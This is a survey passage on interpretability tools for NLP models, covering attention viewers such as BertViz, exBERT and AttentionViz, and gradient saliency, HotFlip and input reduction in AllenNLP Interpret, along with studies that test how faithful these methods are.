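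Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what kind of explanation a person wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one reflects what the model computed. They thought attention could still serve as a plausible explanation, but they told researchers looking for a single faithful one to be careful. Users of an attention viewer can use their tests to check the weights of a particular classifier, but not to determine whether a given head in BERT or GPT-2 affects the output.

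### Weights multiplied by vectors

A head's attention weights also leave out the length of the value vectors they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote a head's output for token *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state of token *j*, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into the value vector, and $W^O$ converts the result back to the size of the hidden state. They proposed measuring the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. In an invented case, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.4. Another with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 contributes 0.8, twice as much for a quarter of the weight.

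They applied this to BERT-base with the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. The separator again received very large weights, but its vectors tended to be short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributed little. This is the mechanism one would expect if, as Clark and colleagues suspected, heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply. Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight.

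Kobayashi and colleagues also tested attention on matching words in a translation, the original use of attention pictures. They trained a German-to-English Transformer and took the German word with the largest attention weight as the match. In the best layer, the alignment error rate was 47.7%. It fell to 29.8% when they matched the German word to the English word just fed into the decoder instead of the one it was about to output. Using vector lengths as well lowered it to 25.0%, between two established alignment programs at 28.4% and 21.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing which English word the weights were matched to.

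These results apply to attention viewers such as BertViz, which draws the separator's lines at full strength even though the separator may add almost nothing to the head's output. A viewer could show the vectors' lengths instead, but it would still describe only one step inside one head. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, and later layers may not use what the head adds.

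### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why researchers were trying to get importance scores from attention. In most of the papers they reviewed, the aim was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the intended user was a model developer, who needs a faithful answer. Saliency methods exist for this purpose. They follow the calculation from the input embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. Computing gradients takes one line of code and one extra pass through the model.

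Pruthi and colleagues trained models to give very little attention to chosen words while still relying on them. An attention heat map of such a model would barely highlight words that a developer needs to see to understand its predictions.

Their argument is narrower than the title suggests. They agree that what attention heads do is a good research question, and they name BertViz and exBERT among tools that could help with counterfactual analysis, the study of how the output changes when the input does. They also concede that some saliency methods are unreliable and that a list of word scores cannot fully explain a deep network. The choice between attention and saliency therefore depends on the question. BertViz suits a researcher who wants to know which tokens head 10 in layer 5 attends to, but not a developer who wants to know which word made a classifier reject a review.

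No later work has settled the dispute in general. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* treats the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations as the resolution, but *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of the original experiments used classifiers. Researchers have therefore had to ask the question again for models that generate text.

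*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the hardest cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received on average 1.1% of the attention when the model used the word and 1.2% when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These averages cover all heads and could hide differences in a few of them, but they don't indicate whether the model will fail.

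### exBERT's corpus search

Ben Hoover and Hendrik Strobelt of IBM built exBERT with Sebastian Gehrmann of Harvard. Strobelt and Gehrmann had both worked on LSTMVis, and exBERT brings that tool's search for similar vectors to Transformers. *exBERT* (Hoover et al., 2019) cites both sides of the attention dispute and warns that reading attention patterns without knowing what the attended vectors contain can lead to faulty interpretations.

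Half of exBERT's screen is an attention viewer inspired by BertViz. The user can combine several heads, hide the separator and other special tokens, and replace a word with BERT's mask token to see what the model would predict there. The other half searches a reference corpus, which must be prepared first. A grammar program labels every word with its part of speech, grammatical relation and, for names, the kind of entity. The language model then processes the same text, and exBERT stores the resulting vectors for every layer.

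When the user selects a token and a layer, exBERT compares the token's hidden state with all the stored hidden states. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way. It then lists the 50 most similar tokens, each shown in its sentence. One histogram counts the labels of these tokens, and another counts the labels of the words they attend to most.

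The user can also search by attention head. exBERT takes the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before the model mixes them, and rescales each to length 1. It then joins them end to end into what the 2019 paper calls a head embedding. To search with only some of the heads, exBERT sets the others to zero. A head's output includes the value vectors, so this search uses information that a drawing of the attention weights leaves out. But the rescaling discards the size of each head's output, so a head that adds almost nothing to the hidden state counts as much as one that adds a lot.

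### What BERT knows about a hidden word

exBERT's main example is a sentence about a girl who runs to a pub "to escape the din of her city", with "escape" replaced by a placeholder. The reference text is *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. The placeholder's own embedding contains no information about the missing word, so any such information in the later hidden states must come from the context.

At layer 1, the nearest neighbours are mostly punctuation marks and determiners, the most common tokens in English, and the placeholder attends mainly to itself. Some verbs appear at layer 5, and verbs dominate at layer 6. Later layers include some prepositions among the neighbours, but at the last layer BERT predicts a verb, such as "see", "hear" or "breathe".

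A search by head finds verbs earlier, at layer 5, where the hidden state is still ambiguous but the heads' combined output already resembles their output for verbs elsewhere in the book. In 18 of the 50 matches, the most-attended word is a direct object, as "din" is here. Hoover and colleagues looked for a single head responsible for this and found none. A search using the six heads that attend most to "din" mostly matched objects of prepositions. A search using heads 6 and 9 came closer to direct objects but also matched determiners. This is consistent with several heads detecting the relation jointly, but 12 heads have 4,095 possible combinations, so finding one that roughly fits a single sentence is weak evidence.

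The version presented at ACL, *exBERT* (2020), repeats the example but places the change in the hidden state later, with no link to verbs at layer 6 and a clear one by layer 9. Some of the difference may come from numbering, which starts at 0 in the 2019 paper but apparently at 1 in the 2020 paper, since the latter mentions a twelfth head in a model with 12 per layer. In both versions, the link to the verb appears in the attention heads before it appears in the hidden state, and that order is a safer finding than the exact layer.

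The 2020 paper also gives an example of a change that attention patterns can fail to show. Given "The man visited the nurse and told", GPT-2 predicts "her" with a probability of 90% and "him" with 6%. When "doctor" replaces "nurse", the probabilities are 18% for "her" and 68% for "him". Hoover and colleagues report that the attention patterns in the last three layers look much the same for both sentences, so a user who saw only those patterns would not notice that the prediction had reversed.

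### A head that looks one word ahead

Hoover and colleagues also examined head 0 in layer 2 of BERT, which attends to the next word. In the example sentence, "her" follows "of", and they used the head's output for "of" to search for tokens with similar outputs. In all 50 matches, the head attended to the next word. The matched tokens were prepositions like "of", and the words after them tended to be possessives such as "her" or "its". Hoover and colleagues inferred that the head has learned to attend to possessives after prepositions, as well as to track position.

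The possessives have a simpler explanation. If the head puts nearly all its attention on the next word, its output for "of" is essentially the value vector of "her". A search for similar outputs will then return tokens that come before words like "her", whatever the head does in other sentences. The matches show that information about the next word passes through the head, but not that the head attends more to possessives than to other words. Testing that would require comparing its attention to both over many sentences.

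The same caution applies to any function inferred from neighbours, because the search always returns 50 tokens, even if none is very similar. Their labels also depend on what the book contains, so 18 direct objects out of 50 means little without knowing how often the same heads attend to direct objects for other tokens. A children's novel from 1900 has few examples of modern or technical language and may lack a good match. Hoover and colleagues used part of Wikipedia for another example, which helps. But when they found a head that links "she" and "her" to "Kim", they could not search for this pattern because the corpus had no labels for which words refer to the same person.

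The exBERT paper acknowledges that a few neighbours of one token may not reflect a head's general behaviour, and recommends using the tool to form hypotheses that statistical tests can check later. According to exBERT's code repository, the tool, unlike BertViz, does not show attention between paired sentences, and its corpus search works only in English. Storing the vectors can take many gigabytes, and searching by head requires changes to the model's code. Only the attention view works without preparation.

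### InterpreT, Dodrio and AttentionViz

Other tools also went beyond attention weights. *VisBERT* (van Aken and Löser, 2020) leaves them out and plots how hidden states change from layer to layer as BERT answers questions. *InterpreT* (Lal, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a tool from Intel Labs, combines such plots with attention maps. It uses t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a flat map so that similar ones tend to lie close together, and follows a chosen token through each layer's map.

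Lal and colleagues demonstrate InterpreT on a BERT model fine-tuned to decide what a pronoun refers to. In one test item, Fred watches TV while George is out buying groceries, and the text ends "After an hour he got back". On InterpreT's map of the last layer, the points for "he" and "George" almost coincide. When "got up" replaces "got back", "Fred" moves much closer to "he". Across the dataset, pairs that the model judged to match lay closer together in the final layers than other pairs. The model wrongly accepted George as well as Fred in the "got up" sentence, and a head that seems to track pronouns attended to both names. The attention matches the model's answer, including the error, but Lal and colleagues did not alter the head to see whether it was responsible. The distances are also hard to interpret, because t-SNE doesn't preserve them reliably and InterpreT makes a separate map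 for each layer.

InterpreT can also summarize each head in one number, such as how closely its attention matches a sentence's grammar. Lal and colleagues used this on a version of BERT with an extra head in each layer that receives external grammatical information. The extra heads clearly followed the grammar only in layers 2, 3, 4 and 11, although they all received the same information. Someone viewing attention in a single layer could easily have missed this.

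*Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) turned this kind of summary into a map of the model, with each head drawn as a circle. Blue circles mark heads that identify some grammatical relation well, by the method Clark and colleagues used, and red circles mark heads that attend to words that carry sentiment or have high saliency scores. A circle's size shows the head's importance, which by default is its largest attention weight, averaged over the dataset. A head that always attends to the previous word would therefore get a large circle even if removing it changed nothing. In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, all the circles are about the same size because every head gives some word a weight close to 1. Dodrio also offers a gradient-based score, which comes closer to measuring an effect on the output. Wang and colleagues mention the dispute over attention and planned a user study, but had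 not yet run it.

Both tools still draw the attention itself for one sentence at a time. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead plots the queries and keys from many sentences together, with one scatterplot per head and a grid of all the heads. A query and a key that lie close together should have a large attention weight between them. But in the raw data the queries and keys often form two separate clouds, so Yeh and colleagues bring them together by adding the same vector *v* to every key. This adds the same amount, $q \cdot v$, to every score for a query *q*, so the attention weights don't change.

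The resulting shapes show at a glance what kind of pattern a head has over a whole dataset, whereas a BertViz user would have to inspect many sentences separately. But the plots contain no value vectors, and Yeh and colleagues leave the information that flows between tokens to future work. They interviewed five researchers about what they wanted from such a tool. One said that visualizing attention could reveal when a model attends to the wrong thing despite answering correctly. Jain and Wallace had questioned this inference four years earlier, and the scatterplots don't show whether attention to the wrong thing affected the answer.

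## AllenNLP Interpret: which input words mattered

When Bastings and Filippova advised researchers to use gradients to find the words behind a prediction, software for this already existed. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019), presented in the system demonstrations at EMNLP that November, describes a toolkit that scores each input word and searches for small edits that change a prediction or leave it intact. (Eric Wallace, the first author, is not the Wallace who co-wrote "Attention is not Explanation".) The toolkit is part of AllenNLP, a research library for language processing from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. AllenNLP runs on PyTorch, a general framework for neural networks.

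AllenNLP Interpret was meant to help developers investigate why a model made a particular prediction. A model can make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. Sameer Singh, who helped create the toolkit, often cited a model that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but had only learned to detect snow, according to InfoQ's *AI Researchers' Open-Source Model Explanation Toolkit AllenNLP Interpret*. Most existing code for finding such problems was written for images or for a single language task. Wallace and colleagues chose gradient methods because these methods work on any differentiable model, with or without attention.

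### From a gradient to one score per word

Training measures a model's error with a loss, typically minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. AllenNLP Interpret uses the same loss but treats the model's own prediction $\hat{y}$ as the label, since the user wants to know why the model predicted what it did, right or wrong. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token *i*, the simplest method, vanilla gradient, computes

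$$L(x) = -\log p(\hat{y} \mid x), \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}, \qquad s_i = \lVert g_i \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_{ik}^2}$$

The gradient $g_i$ has one entry for every coordinate of the embedding, often several hundred. The toolkit reduces it to a single score $s_i$, the length of the vector (its L2 norm). According to the AllenNLP documentation, the software then normalizes the scores, and the web page shades each word by its score. A high score means a small change to the word's embedding would change the loss a lot. Because a length is never negative, the score doesn't show whether the word supports the prediction or counts against it.

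Another method, gradient times input, keeps the sign. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define a word's importance as the drop in the prediction's probability when the word is deleted. Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every word. They estimated it for all words at once, from one forward and one backward pass:

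$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-i}) \approx x_i \cdot \frac{\partial p(\hat{y} \mid x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without token *i*. The dot product estimates what would happen if the word's embedding shrank to zero and the gradient stayed constant along the way. In their experiments, this estimate picked the same words for removal as actually deleting each one.

The two methods can give very different results. In a classifier that just adds up the embeddings and applies one linear layer, every token has the same gradient, so vanilla gradient would give every word the same score, while gradient times input would still tell them apart. But multiplying by the input can hide features that matter. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight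 the ball.

As an invented example, suppose a classifier reads "a dull film" and predicts a negative review with a probability of 0.80. The loss is −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. With embeddings of only two coordinates, the scores might be as follows:

| Token | Embedding $x_i$ | Gradient $g_i$ | L2 norm | Share of total | $-x_i \cdot g_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | 12.5% | −0.02 |
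| dull | (1, −1) | (−0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | 62.5% | 0.70 |
| film | (1, 0.5) | (0.12, −0.16) | 0.20 | 25.0% | −0.04 |

The last column is gradient times input, with a minus sign because this is the gradient of the loss. It estimates how much the loss would rise if the embedding were zero. Both methods single out "dull". "Film" gets a quarter of the vanilla score, but zeroing its embedding would slightly lower the loss. It therefore counts a little against the prediction. A saliency map of the norms would shade "film" as the second most important word without showing the direction of its effect.

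### Flat and noisy gradients

A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the input, so it can be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Something similar can happen when a model is so confident that small changes to a word barely change its output.

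Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input. For coordinate *k* of token *i* and a model output *F*,

$$\mathrm{IG}_{ik} = (x_{ik} - x'_{ik}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{ik}}\, dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the values for all coordinates add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, so users can check the calculation. Programs approximate the average by computing the gradient at a number of steps along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact result, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

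For text, both Sundararajan and colleagues and AllenNLP Interpret use a baseline in which every embedding is zero. No actual text has such embeddings, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero represents no importance. AllenNLP Interpret then takes the L2 norm for each token, as it does for vanilla gradient. The resulting scores have no sign and no longer add up to the change in the output, so the map loses two advantages of integrated gradients.

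SmoothGrad is for gradients that vary erratically. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small to see and found that the gradient for a single pixel changed considerably. They suggested averaging over *n* copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\bar{g}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} g_i(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $g_i(x + \varepsilon_m)$ is the gradient for token *i* in the *m*-th noisy copy, and σ sets the amount of noise. On images, noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and the maps changed little beyond 50 copies. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye, because nobody has a correct map to compare with. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels in an unsmoothed map might matter to the network, in which case smoothing removes accurate information. AllenNLP Interpret adds the noise to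 word embeddings, and the resulting vectors generally don't correspond to any word, which is another reason a smoothed map, though easier to read, may not be more accurate.

### Swapping a word with HotFlip

The toolkit's other two methods edit the text and run the model again. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, originally looked for single characters that would fool a classifier. When they changed "mood" to "mooP" in a news story about Soweto, the classifier went from "World" with a probability of 57% to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. AllenNLP Interpret uses the version for whole words. Replacing a word with embedding $e_a$ by one with embedding $e_b$ at position *i* changes the loss by roughly

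$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

This first-order estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate all the way from the old word to the new one. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, testing every possible one-word swap in "a dull film" would take about 90,000 runs of the model. HotFlip estimates the effect of all of them with a single forward and backward pass.

AllenNLP Interpret begins with the word that has the highest gradient, here "dull". Suppose the candidate replacements include "slow", with embedding (0.8, −0.6), and "vivid", with embedding (−1, 1). The differences from "dull" are (−0.2, 0.4) and (−2, 2), and their dot products with the gradient (−0.30, 0.40) are 0.22 and 1.40. Adding these to the current loss of 0.22 gives about 0.44 for "slow" and 1.62 for "vivid", which correspond to probabilities of 0.64 and 0.20 for a negative review. HotFlip therefore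 tries "vivid" and runs the model to check whether the prediction changes, because the estimate becomes less reliable the further the new embedding is from the old one. If the prediction doesn't change, the search moves on to another word.

Wallace and colleagues also added a targeted version of HotFlip, which looks for swaps that lead to a prediction chosen by the user. HotFlip needs a fixed list of candidate vectors, but in models such as BERT, a word's vector depends on its context. The toolkit therefore builds the list from the last layer that is still independent of context, though the gradient still passes through all the later layers.

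Swapping words can easily change what a sentence means, and then the model should change its prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded very common words such as "the". Under these rules, they found successful attacks with one or two swaps for only 41 test sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly.

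The example in *AllenNLP Interpret* is much looser. In a review ending "I would recommend it to anyone!", the toolkit replaces "anyone" with "inadequate", and the prediction changes from positive to negative. The two words are different parts of speech, so the new sentence is ungrammatical. A person might also find the edited review less positive. The swap shows that one negative word can outweigh "interesting" and "recommend", which is useful to know about a classifier, but it's weak evidence that the classifier misreads sentences people would write.

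### Deleting words with input reduction

Input reduction, from Feng and colleagues, removes as many words as it can without changing the prediction. It works as a loop:

1. Run the model and record its prediction.
2. Use the gradients to compute the importance of each remaining word.
3. Delete the least important word and run the model again.
4. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 2. Otherwise, put the word back and stop.

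Feng and colleagues measured importance with gradient times input. In one of their examples, a model reads a passage about two football teams and correctly answers "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" with "Stanford University". The loop deletes "Broncos" first, although a reader needs that word to know which team the question is about. It then deletes "the", "for", "Bowl" and the other "the". The model gives the same answer to the remaining question, "Where did practice Super?", with at least 90% confidence in both ends of the answer span. It also answers "did practice Super?" correctly, but with only 40% to 50% confidence.

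They also used a wider search that finds shorter results by keeping several partly reduced versions and allowing any of the five least important words to be deleted. Wallace and colleagues classify input reduction as an adversarial attack because the reduced text is usually nonsense, yet the model still gives a confident answer. The surviving words are enough for the model to keep its prediction, but they may not be the words that drove its prediction for the full sentence, because the loop recomputes the gradients on a shorter and stranger text at each step.

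### One procedure for any AllenNLP model

All five methods need the gradient of the loss with respect to the input embeddings. The formulas are the same for every model, but a sentiment classifier returns one label, a reading-comprehension model returns a stretch of text, and BERT returns a word for each masked token. AllenNLP already had a common format that helped with these differences: any model returns a loss when given an input and a label.

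The toolkit first runs the model on the user's text to get a prediction. `predictions_to_labeled_instances` then attaches that prediction to the text as if it were the correct label. This function is the only part that developers have to write separately for each type of model, and it takes three lines of code for a classifier. `get_gradients` then runs the labelled text through the model and computes the loss and its gradient with respect to the embeddings.

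Some models make several predictions at once. For example, a named entity recognition model may tag a person, an organization and a location in the same sentence. If the toolkit computed one loss for all three tags, the gradient would combine each word's effect on all of them. The labelling function therefore returns three copies of the sentence, each with a different tag as its label, and the user gets a separate explanation for each tag. The toolkit handles coreference (grouping expressions that refer to the same thing) the same way, with one copy for each group.

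To collect the gradient, the toolkit places a hook on the embedder, the part of an AllenNLP model that turns tokens into vectors. The hook reads the gradient that reaches the embedder as PyTorch works backward from the loss. This works whether the model uses simple word vectors or BERT, because the hook is in the same place. The Seq2Seq-Vis paper had called for this kind of access, but the hook provides it at only one point in the model and only for reading.

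At its release, the toolkit covered six tasks, including reading comprehension, sentiment classification and filling in hidden words with BERT. It was also easy to extend. Building SmoothGrad on top of vanilla gradient took about ten lines of code, plus five for the demonstration server and one for the web page. Researchers could also run the methods over many texts at once, without the web page, to look for patterns.

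AllenNLP's *Changelog* records a November 2020 fix to the position of the gradient hook for models that join word pieces back into whole words. Until then, the saliency code took these models' gradients at the top of the Transformer, after the joining step, instead of at the input embeddings. The scores therefore applied to hidden states rather than to the words themselves, which was the problem Jain and Wallace had raised with attention weights. Anyone using older saliency maps from such models should check which version of the software produced them.

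### "Nurse" and "in downtown"

In the paper's saliency example, BERT fills in the missing word in "The ... rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It predicts "nurse" with 47.1% probability, ahead of "woman" at 16.4% and "doctor" at 10.0%. The vanilla gradient map highlights "her" and "emergency", and Wallace and colleagues conclude that BERT uses both words to predict "nurse".

This is plausible, since "emergency" suggests a hospital and "her" suggests a woman. But the map shows only that the loss is sensitive to these words. It doesn't show that "her" favours "nurse" over "doctor", which someone worried about gender bias would want to know. A user could test that by replacing "her" with "his" and comparing the probabilities, but the paper doesn't report this experiment.

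In the input reduction example, a model tags a person, an organization and a location in a sentence. The toolkit finds that "named" is enough for the person tag, "at" for the organization and "in downtown" for the location. Wallace and colleagues present the last as a decision rule the model follows, but a single sentence can't establish a rule. A developer would need to try "in downtown" in many other sentences, including some where no place name follows. The same applies to their other findings, such as a model that infers a contradiction between two sentences when the second contains "politics". They also trace a sentiment classifier's incorrect positive prediction to the phrase "tony hawk style", which a developer could search for in the training data.

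In each case, the toolkit estimates which input words influenced the prediction, but it doesn't show the steps between input and output. The map for "nurse" doesn't show which layers combine "her" with "emergency", or whether a few attention heads account for most of the effect, as Vig and colleagues later found for gender bias in GPT-2.

For integrated gradients, this omission follows from a deliberate requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that two networks that give the same outputs for all inputs should get the same scores, however differently they are built. Plain gradients also meet this requirement. The requirement keeps irrelevant details of a network's construction from affecting the scores, but it also means the scores can't distinguish between two ways of computing the same answer.

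Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, integrated gradients, leaves out the network's logic and the interactions between inputs. For example, they consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1, and integrated gradients give the first input all the credit. A method from economics gives each input half. The output would have stayed at 0 if either input had, but a separate score for each input can't show this. In language, "not" and "good" can depend on each other in a similar way. Researchers later tested whether such scores even rank the input words faithfully.

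### The retirement of AllenNLP

A 2020 EMNLP tutorial, *Interpreting Predictions of NLP Models*, used AllenNLP Interpret for its example code. In December 2020, AllenNLP added functions that let users specify the embedding layer of a model from outside the library. The *influence interpreter*, added in April 2021, looks for the training examples, rather than the input words, that most influenced a prediction.

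In 2022, the Allen Institute stopped developing AllenNLP and moved on to Tango, a tool for organizing research code. The last release, version 2.10.1 on October 18, only updated dependencies. In a notice, the maintainers promised to answer questions and fix bugs until December 16, but ruled out new features and further dependency upgrades. The code last changed on November 22, according to Ecosyste.ms, which lists the repository as archived. Version 2.10.1 is still available on PyPI.

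The notice suggests replacements for most parts of the library. For Interpret and the fairness tools, it says "There is no alternative to it" and asks for a volunteer maintainer. Captum, a general PyTorch library, already offered the saliency methods, so the notice was too pessimistic about those. AllenNLP has had no new release since the notice.

AllenNLP's common format made the toolkit general, but it also made the toolkit depend on the library's survival. The code needed regular repairs even while AllenNLP was active. For example, the November 2020 release fixed the search for the embedding layer in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, after an update to Hugging Face's library broke it. Nobody at AllenNLP has made such repairs since 2022, so researchers who want to use the toolkit on a newer model have to adapt the old code or rewrite the methods elsewhere. The saliency methods are fairly easy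 to rewrite because they need little more than a model's gradients.

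## How token-importance methods were tested, and the libraries that followed

A researcher who rewrites AllenNLP's saliency methods for a newer model still has to choose between them, and they often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four methods applied to the same BERT classifier's prediction for a film review. One method gives "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two give it the lowest, and the fourth gives it a middling score. A developer couldn't tell from these results whether the classifier reacts to people's names.

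Researchers cannot check token-importance maps directly, because they do not know which words a trained model relied on. They first tested the methods indirectly, and later built models that they knew relied on particular words.

### Confident answers to "did"

Feng and colleagues devised input reduction and found that it often leaves only one or two words. A reading-comprehension model answers "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with 78% confidence. When the question is reduced to "did", the model gives the same answer with 91% confidence.

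The researchers tested whether the remaining words meant anything to people by showing crowd workers either the original or the reduced version of 200 correctly predicted examples from each of three tasks. With the reduced version, the workers' F1 in reading comprehension fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on questions about images fell from 76% to 41%. When the workers chose between the reduced text and a text of the same length made by deleting words at random, they picked each about half the time.

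Feng and colleagues mainly blame the models, which are overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, the average reduced question in reading comprehension grew from 2.3 words to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. So at least part of the nonsense came from the models' learned overconfidence rather than from the importance scores.

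Another of their findings does count against the scores. In a question about who "won free advertisement", "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after the loop deleted a single supposedly unimportant word. In this example, a word's contribution depended heavily on which other words were present, whereas a heat map suggests that each word contributes a fixed amount.

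### The same predictions with different maps

*Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Junlin Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020), which shares four authors with AllenNLP Interpret, then examined whether a developer could hide from an outside auditor what a model relies on. Wang and colleagues combined fine-tuned BERT models with a small second network that barely affects the output but dominates the gradients. The combined models made the same predictions as the originals for 99% of sentiment examples and 98% of sentence pairs.

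The saliency maps changed almost completely. Vanilla gradient ranked the first word of the sentence highest in 99.5% of the sentiment examples, up from 8.3%, and SmoothGrad did so in 98.3%, up from 7.9%. A separate version of the experiment drew attention to very common words such as "the". These made up 62% of the words left after input reduction, up from 22%, and HotFlip wasted its first swaps on them.

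They also trained a deliberately biased model to distinguish surgeons' biographies from other physicians'. Before the manipulation, gendered pronouns got gradient scores 15% above the average word's. Afterward, they scored 56% below average, so an auditor using this method could easily have missed the bias.

Integrated gradients mostly resisted the manipulation, ranking the first word highest in 2.8% of the sentiment examples, up from 2.2%, although a stronger manipulation raised the figure to 47.8%. A likely reason for the resistance is that steep slopes that lead to no lasting change in the output largely cancel out along the path from the baseline. Wang and colleagues instead credit the requirement that networks with identical outputs get identical scores, but this is less likely because plain gradients also meet that requirement and they failed.

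This worst case shows that correct predictions are no evidence of a trustworthy map, though it doesn't show that maps of untampered models are wrong. Wang and colleagues advise auditors to use several methods that differ as much as possible.

### Masking the top-ranked words

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared token-importance methods on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network, each trained on sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. They used five criteria. To measure faithfulness, they masked 10% of the words, then 20% and so on, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recorded how fast the model's performance fell. They also measured how well the scores matched words that human annotators had marked and how well they indicated the model's confidence. The last two criteria were whether scores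 were similar when two models processed a text similarly, and when one model processed two texts similarly.

Each method's overall score was the average of its scores on the five criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient methods came first in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. LIME, which masks random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions, came first in the other two.

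How a gradient vector was reduced to a single score mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT on tweets, gradient times input scored 0.754 with the L2 norm but 0.307 with the mean, in which positive and negative coordinates can cancel. Random scores got 0.185. For BERT on film reviews, four of the nine configurations did worse than random scores. These averages should be interpreted with care because they combine faithfulness with agreement with people, and Atanasova and colleagues found that the two don't necessarily go together.

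Masking tests have since become standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common measures, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced. If *r* is the set of words that a method highlights in the text *x*, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted words. Good highlighting should give high comprehensiveness, because the prediction suffers without these words, and low sufficiency, because they are enough by themselves.

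But the reduced question "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 expected of a perfect explanation. Any fragment that keeps the model confident scores well, even if it is nonsense. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the general problem that texts with words removed differ from anything in the model's training data. It also criticizes gradients for failing to predict the effect of a realistic edit.

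Comprehensiveness is harder to interpret for models that generate text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) finds that comprehensiveness stays limited because a model can write a plausible sentence from memory after the relevant source sentences are removed. A method can therefore score low even when it highlighted the right sentences.

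### A shortcut planted in the training data

Bastings and colleagues avoided these problems by deciding in advance what the model would rely on. They added made-up tokens to the vocabulary, one for each label. They copied some of the training texts, inserted one of the tokens at a random position in each copy, and set the copy's label to match the token, regardless of the original text. The copies enlarged the training data by 20%.

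Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. Models trained on the mixed data labelled at least 99.7% of new texts correctly when every text contained a shortcut. Models with the same design but trained only on the original data got 50% right on these texts, the same as guessing, so the other words didn't help predict the label. A saliency method should therefore rank the planted token first. In an ordinary review, the correct ranking is unknown, because "dull", "slow" and "never" may all have contributed by unknown amounts.

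Two harder shortcuts used a pair of tokens. In one, the label token counted only if another special token was also present. In the other, the order of the two tokens decided the label. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top in short film-review sentences.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
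|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
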